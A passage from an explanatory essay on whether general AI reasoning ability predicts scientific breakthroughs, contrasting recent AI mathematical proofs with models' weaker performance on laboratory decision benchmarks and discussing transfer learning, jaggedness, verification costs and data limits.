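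The models also range in size from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor often merely reflects a model's size. Big models beat small ones at nearly everything, as older children beat younger ones. Such a factor still helps predict scores when sizes vary, but it is less helpful for choosing between two models of the same size.

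### Abilities that no model has

A deeper problem with using a general factor to predict scientific breakthroughs is that the factor comes from differences between models, so it can't include an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. If every pupil in a class can read, the ability to read won't explain any of the differences in their exam marks. The ADeLe Team, who develop a rival way of measuring AI abilities, think this is one reason why some studies of language models find one factor while others find two or three. If no existing model can choose a good target for an Alzheimer's drug, no analysis of existing models will show whether that ability correlates with the others.

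Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. An analysis of models alone would miss this contrast, and no single score can represent both patterns. In the summer of 2026, researchers therefore extended Epoch AI's index from one axis to four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests.

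The researchers estimate that the best models were above every group of humans on the science axis, including committees of experts, but that individual experts were ahead on abstract puzzles. They caution that scores on the science benchmarks depend more on wide recall than on the ability to do research. The estimates are also fragile. Only 6% of the table of scores was filled in, and the axes became stable only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

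The ADeLe Team start from a list of 18 abilities instead of extracting factors from the scores. They rate how much of each ability a question demands, then compare these demands with a model's ability profile. For tasks new to the method, they tried to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for exam-style questions, but it requires a good idea of what a question demands, which is often unclear for an unsolved problem.

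### How much room does a correlation of 0.73 leave?

Suppose that scores on two tests follow normal distributions (bell curves) and have an ordinary correlation of 0.73. Epoch AI's figure is a rank correlation, but the difference is small in this case. Suppose also that a model scores two standard deviations above the average model on the first test, which puts it in roughly the top 2%.

- Its expected score on the second test is 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 standard deviations above average.
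- The standard deviation around that expectation is √(1 − 0.73²), or about 0.68.
- A score of 1 is 0.46 below the expectation. The chance of falling below it is about 25%.

The model will probably be good at the second test, but there is a one in four chance that it won't even be one standard deviation above average. The odds change a lot with the correlation:

| Correlation between the tests | Expected score on the second test | Chance of scoring below 1 | Chance of scoring below average |
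|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 59% | 19% |
| 0.73 | 1.46 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 3% | Less than 0.01% |

A weak spot becomes likely as the number of tests grows. Suppose there are ten further tests, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.73, and a single general factor explains all of the correlations. The model then has a nearly three-in-four chance of falling below 1 on at least one of the ten. We should therefore expect a jagged profile from one strong factor that leaves some of the variation unexplained, although the ADeLe Team call it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged.

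One limit of the illustration is that standard deviations aren't a natural unit of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a step on scales such as IQ or Epoch AI's index depends on the statistical assumptions behind the scale. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the distances between them.

The other limit, more important here, is that a correlation only predicts how a model will do compared with other models. The best model may still fail to solve the problem. The definitions that compare machines with people have the same limit.

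### Why do the scores rise together?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers must improve separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers do the work needed to meet that demand.

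Benchmark scores look about the same in a deep world and a contingent world, but the reasons to expect progress on a scientific problem are very different. In a deep world, a proof of a famous conjecture is good evidence that the same model will also reason better about Alzheimer's. In a contingent world, the proof is mostly evidence that someone trained the model well in mathematics. Someone would also have to train it well in Alzheimer's research, where attempts are much harder to score.

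The history of AI includes both abilities confined to one field and abilities that carried over to others. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models trained only on ordinary web text, yet they soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as slight evidence for a contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. That weakness had gone by November 2026, when an Anthropic mathematician announced the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This success fits either account, because Anthropic may have improved its models' general ability or trained them harder in mathematics.

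Developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which Epoch AI considers stronger evidence for a contingent world. This is not decisive, because developers might also spend heavily in a deep world if the specialised training improved everything else too. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

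### Training on one subject and testing on another

A more direct test is to train a model on one subject and see whether it improves at others. Researchers call this improvement transfer. We should expect plenty of transfer in a deep world and very little in a contingent one.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that most had gained little outside mathematics. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by imitation, reproducing a stronger model's worked solutions, while another learned from its own attempts by reinforcement. The table gives the percentage scores for the original model, one of the imitation copies and the reinforcement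 copy.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods taught mathematics well. Imitation made the model worse at programming, medicine and following instructions, while reinforcement improved every score in the table. Training on mathematics alone raised the science score by 15 points, which is hard to explain if the abilities are entirely separate, but it raised the medicine score by less than 3 points.

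A 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* traces the difference to whether the model learns from its own attempts, regardless of the form of the training signal. A model that learns from someone else's solutions changes more internally and can lose abilities it already had. How much ability transfers therefore depends partly on the training method, which neither of Epoch AI's accounts mentions.

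In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that gains from reinforcement learning did not, on average, carry over to other subjects. They compared 18 models before and after this training on 16 benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models were trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Results varied widely between models. Outside the training subjects, one model gained 24 points and another lost 28. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they were trained on, so some of the results may reflect bad training more than poor transfer.

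Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training in mathematics also improved the model's programming, but training in either mathematics or programming made it worse at a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. The researchers suggest that skills transfer between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal or medical question may require weighing conflicting evidence. Training on the less exact subjects improved the model's mathematics but made it worse at those same subjects. Hu and colleagues attribute this to how much the questions in those subjects differ from one another.

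Mathematics training may have helped with science in one study and harmed performance in medicine and law in the other partly because the studies started with different models. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had learned only to predict text, so almost any practice at answering questions might have helped it. Hu and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one, so fewer easy improvements remained.

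A model can also score higher by learning how to format its answers, without reasoning any better. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models trained to find counterexamples to false theorems and then given other mathematics tests. The original model scored 13% on one of these tests, largely because it didn't write its answers in the format the marking program required. Imitation training taught it the format, and its score rose to 55%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, a smaller gain but better evidence of improved reasoning.

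*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed experiments on transfer to science, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Mathematics training raised the model's score on graduate-level science questions by 9 percentage points, a third of the 27-point gain from science training. The gain from mathematics may have little to do with understanding science, because it brought the score to only 19.6%, and random guessing among the four options would get 25%.

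Their other results don't have this problem. Training on logic problems raised the logic score from 21% to 98%, but training on mathematics raised it only to 30%. The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 13 points lower on science than one trained only on science, whereas training on mathematics first helped slightly. The researchers suspect that mathematics scores rise so easily, whatever the training, because the model's earlier training included a lot of mathematics. If so, some apparent transfer comes from bringing out knowledge the model already had, which would help less with unsolved problems.

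Mathematics may be a poor choice of subject for building general ability. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one of six areas at a time and measured the effect on the other five. Mathematics was among the least transferable. Practice with tables of data raised the score on simulation tasks by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for mathematics. Training on a random mixture of all six areas worked better than training on any single area, even when the test was in that area. This could happen in a deep world, because each area helps with the others. The result also gives developers a good reason to train on as many subjects as they can, as they would in a contingent world.

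Transfer between tasks is real and sometimes large, but it is strongest between similar tasks and can be negative between different ones. These experiments all used models far smaller than the ones behind the recent proofs, and transfer might be stronger in larger models. Hu and colleagues saw no sign of this, but the largest model they tested had only 32 billion parameters.

For science, it matters whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks that require judgement. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that skill transfers better from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the other way round. Models that practised on ordinary chat requests, with another AI scoring their answers, improved at mathematics and programming almost as much as models that practised on mathematics. When models were rewarded only for matching a known solution, their improvement on open-ended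 requests soon levelled off. These requests were things that people ask a chatbot, with AI judges rating the replies, and answering them is very different from deciding whether an experiment is worth a year of a laboratory's time.

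## Why do the same models solve famous problems in mathematics and struggle to choose experiments?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had solved ten major open problems in mathematics. In September the released version, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria on a test made from 20 real decisions in biology laboratories. This was the best result among five leading models.

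Mathematicians can often check a proposed answer quickly, cheaply and with near certainty, while biologists usually can't. That difference affects both how models learn and how they search for answers, and it explains the gap better than ignorance of biology does. Ignorance seems to be only part of the reason, because GPT-6 Astra often had the facts it needed and failed to act on them.

### From a jagged frontier to a jaggedness index

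Researchers noticed that machines had uneven abilities long before anyone called them "jagged". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers needed little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for basic perception.

The word "jagged" comes from an experiment on office work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks to do with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The researchers called the boundary between what AI can and can't do a "jagged frontier" because tasks that look equally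 hard can fall on opposite sides of it.

In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post to describe models that could solve complex mathematics problems but answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase* that Ethan Mollick, who had worked on the consultant study, replied three minutes later to point out the earlier phrase, and that Karpathy admitted he might have come across it.

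Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, so The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* goes too far in making the stronger claim that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. The essay is more convincing about the effect of small changes to a question. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this.

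Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations a model's score lies above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme score can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z values:

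J = √[(1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the value for task i, and z̄ is the average value. A model has a J of 0 if it beats people by the same margin at every task, or if it is equally bad at every task.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. In the contest, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99.

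| Model | z in mathematics | z in visual puzzles | Average z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z values. The newer model is better at both tasks. It is also less jagged, because it improved more at its weaker task.

The index depends heavily on which people and tasks the researchers choose. The mathematics baseline comes from strong contestants. Most ordinary adults would score close to zero in that contest, so comparing the models with them would push both to the limit of 3 and raise their indices to about 2.0 and 1.3. The index is also limited to describing how uneven a model is at things people can already do. It couldn't register a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, because every human score on that problem is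 zero, which makes the standard deviation zero and z undefined.

### The record in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year saw four. The number of mentions measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is not the same as how hard it is. But the jump is far too large to be a quirk of the ranking.

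djbinder found no support for the idea that AI solved famous problems by looking for counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture and is often easy to check, but among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A rise in the number of papers would be weaker evidence of progress. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions in some areas doubled in less than a year, but that the value of the additional work was hard to judge.

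OpenAI made the largest release on 6 October 2026, publishing 722 papers on 372 open problems after giving a model about 4,000 to try (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete, computer-checked proof in Lean. It has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

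One of the papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis says that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The standard estimate of the number of primes below x is therefore wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower that bound to roughly x^(1/2).

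The full proof followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it while working with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) adds that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A computer can therefore confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it, whereas biologists have to test a drug in people to learn whether it works.

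Even in mathematics, where it didn't need to run experiments, OpenAI's model produced no result for about nine in ten of the problems it tried. Broad reasoning ability didn't guarantee success there either, at least for that model and the amount of computing it had.

### Twenty laboratory decisions

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests models on 20 decisions from the records of wet labs, which do physical experiments on chemicals, cells or organisms. The records cover drug discovery and genomics, and models are unlikely to have seen them online. For each decision, the model is given what the lab knew at the time and must commit to the next step. The test compares its answer with what the lab decided, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

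GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Grok 4.7 met 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 met 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4%. Each model attempted each task once, and the margins of error for the top two overlap almost completely, so these results don't show which of the two is better. The models mostly failed the same criteria, and 182 of the 406 were not met by any of them.

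The models did much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. Across all five, they met 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something was, and 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no model met any of them.

In one task, a compound that kills cells also strongly activated a set of genes controlled by NF-κB, a protein involved in inflammation. No experiment had tested whether this activation caused the cell death or only accompanied it. Four of the five models designed the right experiment to find out but ranked it second.

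Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every model had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task for GPT-6 Astra. The hints pointed to evidence the model already had, without stating the answer. In the NF-κB task, the hint was to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. GPT-6 Astra then got all five decisions right, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

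Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. The results with hints support this, but the hints also identify which evidence matters, and working that out is much of the skill the test is meant to measure. Whoever wrote the hints knew what the laboratory had decided, while a scientist facing a new question has no such help. Luck may also have played a part, because GPT-6 Astra attempted each hinted task only once, and on a second attempt at five failed tasks it might have solved one or two without any hint.

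The overall scores also need careful interpretation. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed easily, which lowers the scores. They treat the laboratory's decision as the right answer, although another choice may have been just as good. Their company, Gamow Labs, offers to produce more such tasks for AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to show that models need them. The announcement gives no score for biologists working from the same records, so 40.8% might be closer to expert performance than it seems. The gap between interpreting and choosing is harder to dismiss, because it appears within the same tasks and the same models.

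### Other tests of scientific work

Models struggle to choose experiments partly because they misread the evidence beforehand. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, whereas earlier benchmarks often used images selected for publication.

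GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks when OpenAI let it reason at length, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) ("The AI scientist's last hurdle"). When counting bacterial colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. In another task, it told two patterns of DNA bands apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony.

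DeepTech深科技 also describes a test called AI Scientists' Last Exam, which connected seven models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore. In 4,079 real experiments, the models proposed recipes, machines mixed them, and the models received the measurements. One task was to match a target colour by mixing ingredients, usually within 12 rounds. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney and 15 in Singapore met the strict standard. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs succeeded.

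In some runs the researchers secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong amounts partway through. Claude retested an old recipe, got a different result and concluded that something had changed, but kept mixing data from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi noticed the inconsistency and attributed it to noise. Gemini had the best score for optimising real experiments, yet it did not recover in any of its three attempts. This problem doesn't arise in mathematics, because the axioms stay the same during a proof.

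Models can struggle even when someone else has already collected the data. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tested 15 models on six kinds of question about scientific data. The researchers generated 50 artificial datasets from stored equations so that a program could calculate the correct answers. The table gives percentage scores on open-ended questions for GPT-5.4, which scored highest overall, and for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, before and after the researchers trained it on similar questions.

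| Kind of question | GPT-5.4 | Llama before training | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: summarise the measurements | 94.8 | 10.3 | 92.8 |
| Inferential: test a claim about a wider phenomenon | 67.3 | 3.5 | 63.5 |
| Exploratory: find patterns that suggest a hypothesis | 53.8 | 8.3 | 39.8 |
| Causal: estimate the effect of a change | 52.8 | 7.8 | 41.5 |
| Mechanistic: explain the process behind a result | 47.0 | 0.0 | 45.3 |
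| Predictive: estimate unknown or future values | 34.5 | 0.5 | 36.0 |

GPT-5.4 almost always summarised the data correctly but scored 47% on explaining the underlying process. That score rose to 83% when it could choose from a list of possible answers. Recognising a good explanation is easier than producing one, and a list gives the model a chance to guess. Shi and colleagues found that the more advanced models usually identified the right variables, then chose the wrong analysis or drew a conclusion that the data didn't support.

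Comparing these results with the record in mathematics isn't quite fair, because people chose the mathematical problems. OpenAI gave its model 4,000 questions that people had already judged worth answering, and Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis himself and guided the search. In LabBench, the model has to decide what to ask next. If mathematicians tested models on choosing which conjecture deserves a year of work, the models might score lower in mathematics too.

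### Practice that marks itself

Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts to prove a theorem in Lean and the proof checker accepts two. Training then makes the reasoning in those two more likely. If all 64 fail, the scores don't show which attempts were better, and if all 64 succeed, the model has little left to learn from that theorem. Developers therefore want problems that the model solves some of the time, and they can move to harder ones as it improves.

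A model's practice attempts are harder to score with experiments than with a proof checker. At $5,000 each, a million experiments would cost $5 billion, and many would take weeks. The scores would also be less reliable. A correct proof passes every time, but a well-chosen experiment can fail because someone dispensed the wrong amount of liquid, and a badly chosen one can succeed by luck.

It is also unclear what counts as a successful experiment. Ruling out a promising drug target is disappointing but may save ten years of work. A scoring program that rewards positive results would teach the model to avoid such experiments. LabBench avoids this problem by scoring answers against a real laboratory's decision, but biologists then have to find and check every task by hand.

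Morris and colleagues suggest that training with automatically checked rewards may make a model's abilities more uneven, because it pushes the model towards specific goals. This fits the models' record, though research shows that training in mathematics can sometimes improve performance in other subjects.

### What a search costs

Checking also matters after training, when a model is looking for the answer to a new problem. Suppose each proposal has a chance p of being right, costs g to produce and costs c to check. A solver who keeps going until one succeeds will need 1/p proposals on average, so:

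average cost of finding a right answer = (g + c) ÷ p

Checking proposals takes both money and time, but it is simplest to start with money and ignore the cost of producing the proposals. If one proposal in 1,000 is right, finding it costs about $1,000 when each check costs $1, and about $5 million when each check is a $5,000 assay (a laboratory test of what a substance does).

| Share of proposals that are right | Total cost with a $1 check | Total cost with a $5,000 assay |
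|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $10 | $50,000 |

If a model improves so that one in 100 of its proposals is right instead of one in 1,000, it needs on average 900 fewer checks to find a right one. That saves $900 in mathematics and $4.5 million in the laboratory. Good judgement therefore saves the most money where checks are expensive, but models also get the least practice at it there.

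The real costs are likely to be higher than these averages. After 1,000 assays, the laboratory still has a 37% chance of having found nothing, and it needs about 3,000 assays, or $15 million, for a 95% chance of success. It must also pay for more tests to rule out false positives. If an assay wrongly passes 1% of bad proposals, testing 1,000 proposals will produce about ten false positives alongside the single right answer.

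Experiments also take time. A laboratory that runs 20 week-long assays at a time needs 50 weeks to run 1,000. It could finish sooner by running them all at once, but then it couldn't use early results to choose later experiments.

Mathematical searches have been cheap by comparison. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that generating the text to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its usual prices for an earlier model. For the October release, Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the 4,000 attempts behind the 372 results raise that to about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Even the highest of these figures would pay for only two $5,000 assays.

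A model can also fail more often and still be useful when its answers are easy to check. OpenAI's model produced nothing for more than 3,600 problems, which hardly matters because each failure used only some computing time. A laboratory might soon stop asking for a model's advice if following it wasted nine experiments in ten.

Checking mathematics can still take a lot of work, however. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, Johnson describes 30 mathematicians gathering at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to ten problems in a project called First Proof. Between them, four systems received passing grades on seven of the ten problems. Somebody has to read a proof written in ordinary prose. Even with Lean, people must confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, a point Yates raised on the day of the Riemann announcement. Checking the statement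 is usually far less work than checking the proof. In OpenAI's paper on the zeros of the zeta function, the argument takes 199 pages and the formal statement takes nine lines.

Some laboratory checks are also easy to run, and models do better there. DeepTech深科技 describes a project in which OpenAI connected GPT-5, an older model, to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed mixtures for producing proteins outside living cells, and robots tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by about 40% compared with the previous record. Robotic testing accounts for part of this success, because with 36,000 tests the model could make many poor guesses and still find a good mixture. The models that tried to match a colour with eight ingredients had only 12 rounds, and they failed every time.

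### What scientists don't write down

Models learn mathematics from unusually complete records. A published proof is meant to contain everything a trained reader needs to check it, and a proof in Lean leaves out nothing. Papers also state open problems precisely enough for a model to start work on them.

A biology paper leaves out much more than a mathematical proof does. It usually omits the experiments that failed and the reasons for trying one before another. Someone who reads only published papers would struggle to learn which promising ideas usually fail. Periodic Labs, a company founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is trying to supply this missing information by running its own automated laboratories and training models on the results, including failures.

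Laboratories also depend on craft knowledge, meaning practical skill that people pick up by working alongside others and seldom write down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. No one built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some of those people didn't know which details were important.

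Mathematicians have craft knowledge too, such as a sense of which approach is worth a month of work. Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to scientists in other fields, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that the intuition for setting up an experiment "feels like witchcraft to me". He suspects that mathematicians' way of connecting abstract objects seems like magic to biologists. An AI can acquire a mathematician's intuition by trying thousands of approaches and seeing which ones pass the checker, but it has no comparable way to learn how a cell culture looks the day before it dies.

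A LabBench task gives an example of this kind of knowledge. The laboratory was using an enzyme to cut DNA and had to choose between several settings. One gave pieces mostly about 210 letters long, with few large ones. Another gave pieces typically 238 letters long but left a lot of DNA uncut. The laboratory chose the first, but all five models chose the second, apparently because its typical length was greater. GPT-6 Astra switched to the laboratory's choice after a hint to judge the whole range of sizes. An experienced technician would probably check the whole range out of habit and might never think to mention it.

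### What more training could fix

Models often fail to use knowledge they already have, and more training could probably fix much of this. The hint about the range of sizes is a general rule, and a model could learn it from enough examples of good decisions. It is encouraging that training raised Llama, with only 8 billion parameters, from 5% to 53% overall on the data-analysis benchmark, close to GPT-5.4's 58%. But this was much easier than learning to judge an unfamiliar experiment, because the practice questions came from the same templates and invented datasets as the test. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to set out its answers.

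Visual mistakes also look fixable. Developers can produce any number of artificial images with known colony counts, and GPT-6 Astra already scored 23 percentage points higher on BioBasicsBench than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

Simulated laboratories are one way to avoid slow rewards, because a model can run as many simulated experiments as the developer can afford. But it is hard to make the simulation realistic enough. In the automated-laboratory test, GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimising simulated experiments and 16.46 for real ones. If a model practises in a simulation where every machine works perfectly, it may not learn to notice a faulty one. Developers can add faults to the simulation, but only the kinds they know about.

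Craft knowledge is a harder case because there are no records of it for a model to learn from. Somebody would first have to film technicians at work, keep the failed results and ask scientists to explain their choices as they make them. This is expensive but possible, and automated laboratories make part of it easier because they log every step.

Training can reduce the number of assays a laboratory needs, though it can't make cells grow faster or an assay cheaper. Suppose a computer model could reject 99% of the wrong proposals and always keep the right one, at a few cents per proposal. Of 1,000 proposals, about 11 would reach the laboratory, and the $5 million search would cost about $55,000. Building a model that accurate usually takes measurements of thousands of similar compounds, which researchers have for only some diseases.

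## Can better reasoning make up for missing data?

A better reasoner can often learn more from the same data, but it can't deduce a fact that the data leave open. Even Amodei, who expects AI to speed biology up enormously, counts data among the main obstacles to applying intelligence to biology. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his list: "data, the speed of the physical world, and intrinsic complexity". It is often hard to know in advance whether existing records contain the answer to a given problem.

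### Two theories and an eclipse

In Newton's theory, gravity is a force between masses, while in Einstein's general relativity it is the curving of space and time by mass. Their predictions for a falling apple differ by about one part in a billion, which no ordinary camera could detect. Someone who had only films of falling apples could study them forever without finding out which theory is right. The question is underdetermined, meaning that the available data fit both answers.

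The theories' predictions differ much more for starlight that passes close to the sun. If light falls like everything else, Newton's theory implies that the sun bends it by about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity implies 1.75. Stars near the sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so two British expeditions photographed them during the eclipse of 1919. Their measurements were much closer to Einstein's figure.

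Reasoning has also drawn new conclusions from old data. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference. The measurements were decades old, but nobody had known what they were evidence for. A superintelligence might find many such cases in biology, where researchers have published far more data than anyone can read.

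Other biological questions are more like the apple. In the LabBench task about NF-κB, for example, the existing results couldn't show whether activating the inflammation genes killed the cells or only accompanied their death. To find out, somebody has to block the activation and see whether the cells still die.

### How many experiments does it take?

Information theory can measure how much data a question needs. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a disease has 1,000 possible drug targets, only one is right, and all are equally likely. A perfect yes-or-no experiment can at best halve the list, to 500, then 250, and so on. Finding the target takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, so it requires at least ten experiments.

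A laboratory that tests one target at a time will need about 500 tests on average to find the right one among 1,000. A better reasoner could cut that to about ten by choosing experiments that each split the remaining candidates evenly. Such experiments may not exist, though, because switching off 500 genes at once would kill most cells.

Real assays also make mistakes. If an assay is right with probability p and its errors are random, each result provides at most this much information:

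bits per result = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

An assay that is right 80% of the time provides 1 − 0.258 − 0.464, or about 0.278 bits of information. Dividing 9.97 bits by 0.278 gives about 36 assays.

| How often the assay is right | Most bits per result | Fewest assays to find one target in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 11 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 36 |
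| 60% | 0.03 | 344 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

These minimums apply to every reasoner, however intelligent, and confidence in the answer requires more assays. They also depend on errors averaging out when the laboratory repeats a test. If the assay is wrong because cells in a dish lack something that brain cells have, it will be wrong in the same way every time.

There are two good replies to this argument. One is that scientists never start with 1,000 equally likely targets. Suppose a reasoner that has read every paper on the disease can cut the list to 20. Finding one target in 20 takes 4.3 bits, so the minimum falls from 36 assays to 16. This could be a large benefit of AI, but the knowledge in those papers came from earlier experiments, so the reasoner is using old data. And if it leaves the right target off the list, no number of assays on those 20 will find it.

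The other reply is that one large experiment can return far more than one bit. The data behind *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* include two screens that tested changes to 1,543 and 1,092 genes. Each screen measured gene activity across the genome in more than 170,000 cells.

But most of the bits in a large experiment may have little to do with the question. Suppose a laboratory tests all 1,000 targets at once with the 80% assay. About 200 wrong targets will pass, and the right one has a one in five chance of failing. The 1,000 results provide only about 1.2 bits of information about which target is right, so the laboratory would need at least nine such screens to identify it. That may still be much faster than 36 assays in a row. A screen that measures more about each cell could do better, though even a detailed screen of leukaemia cells may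 reveal almost nothing about Alzheimer's.

### "That Alien Message"

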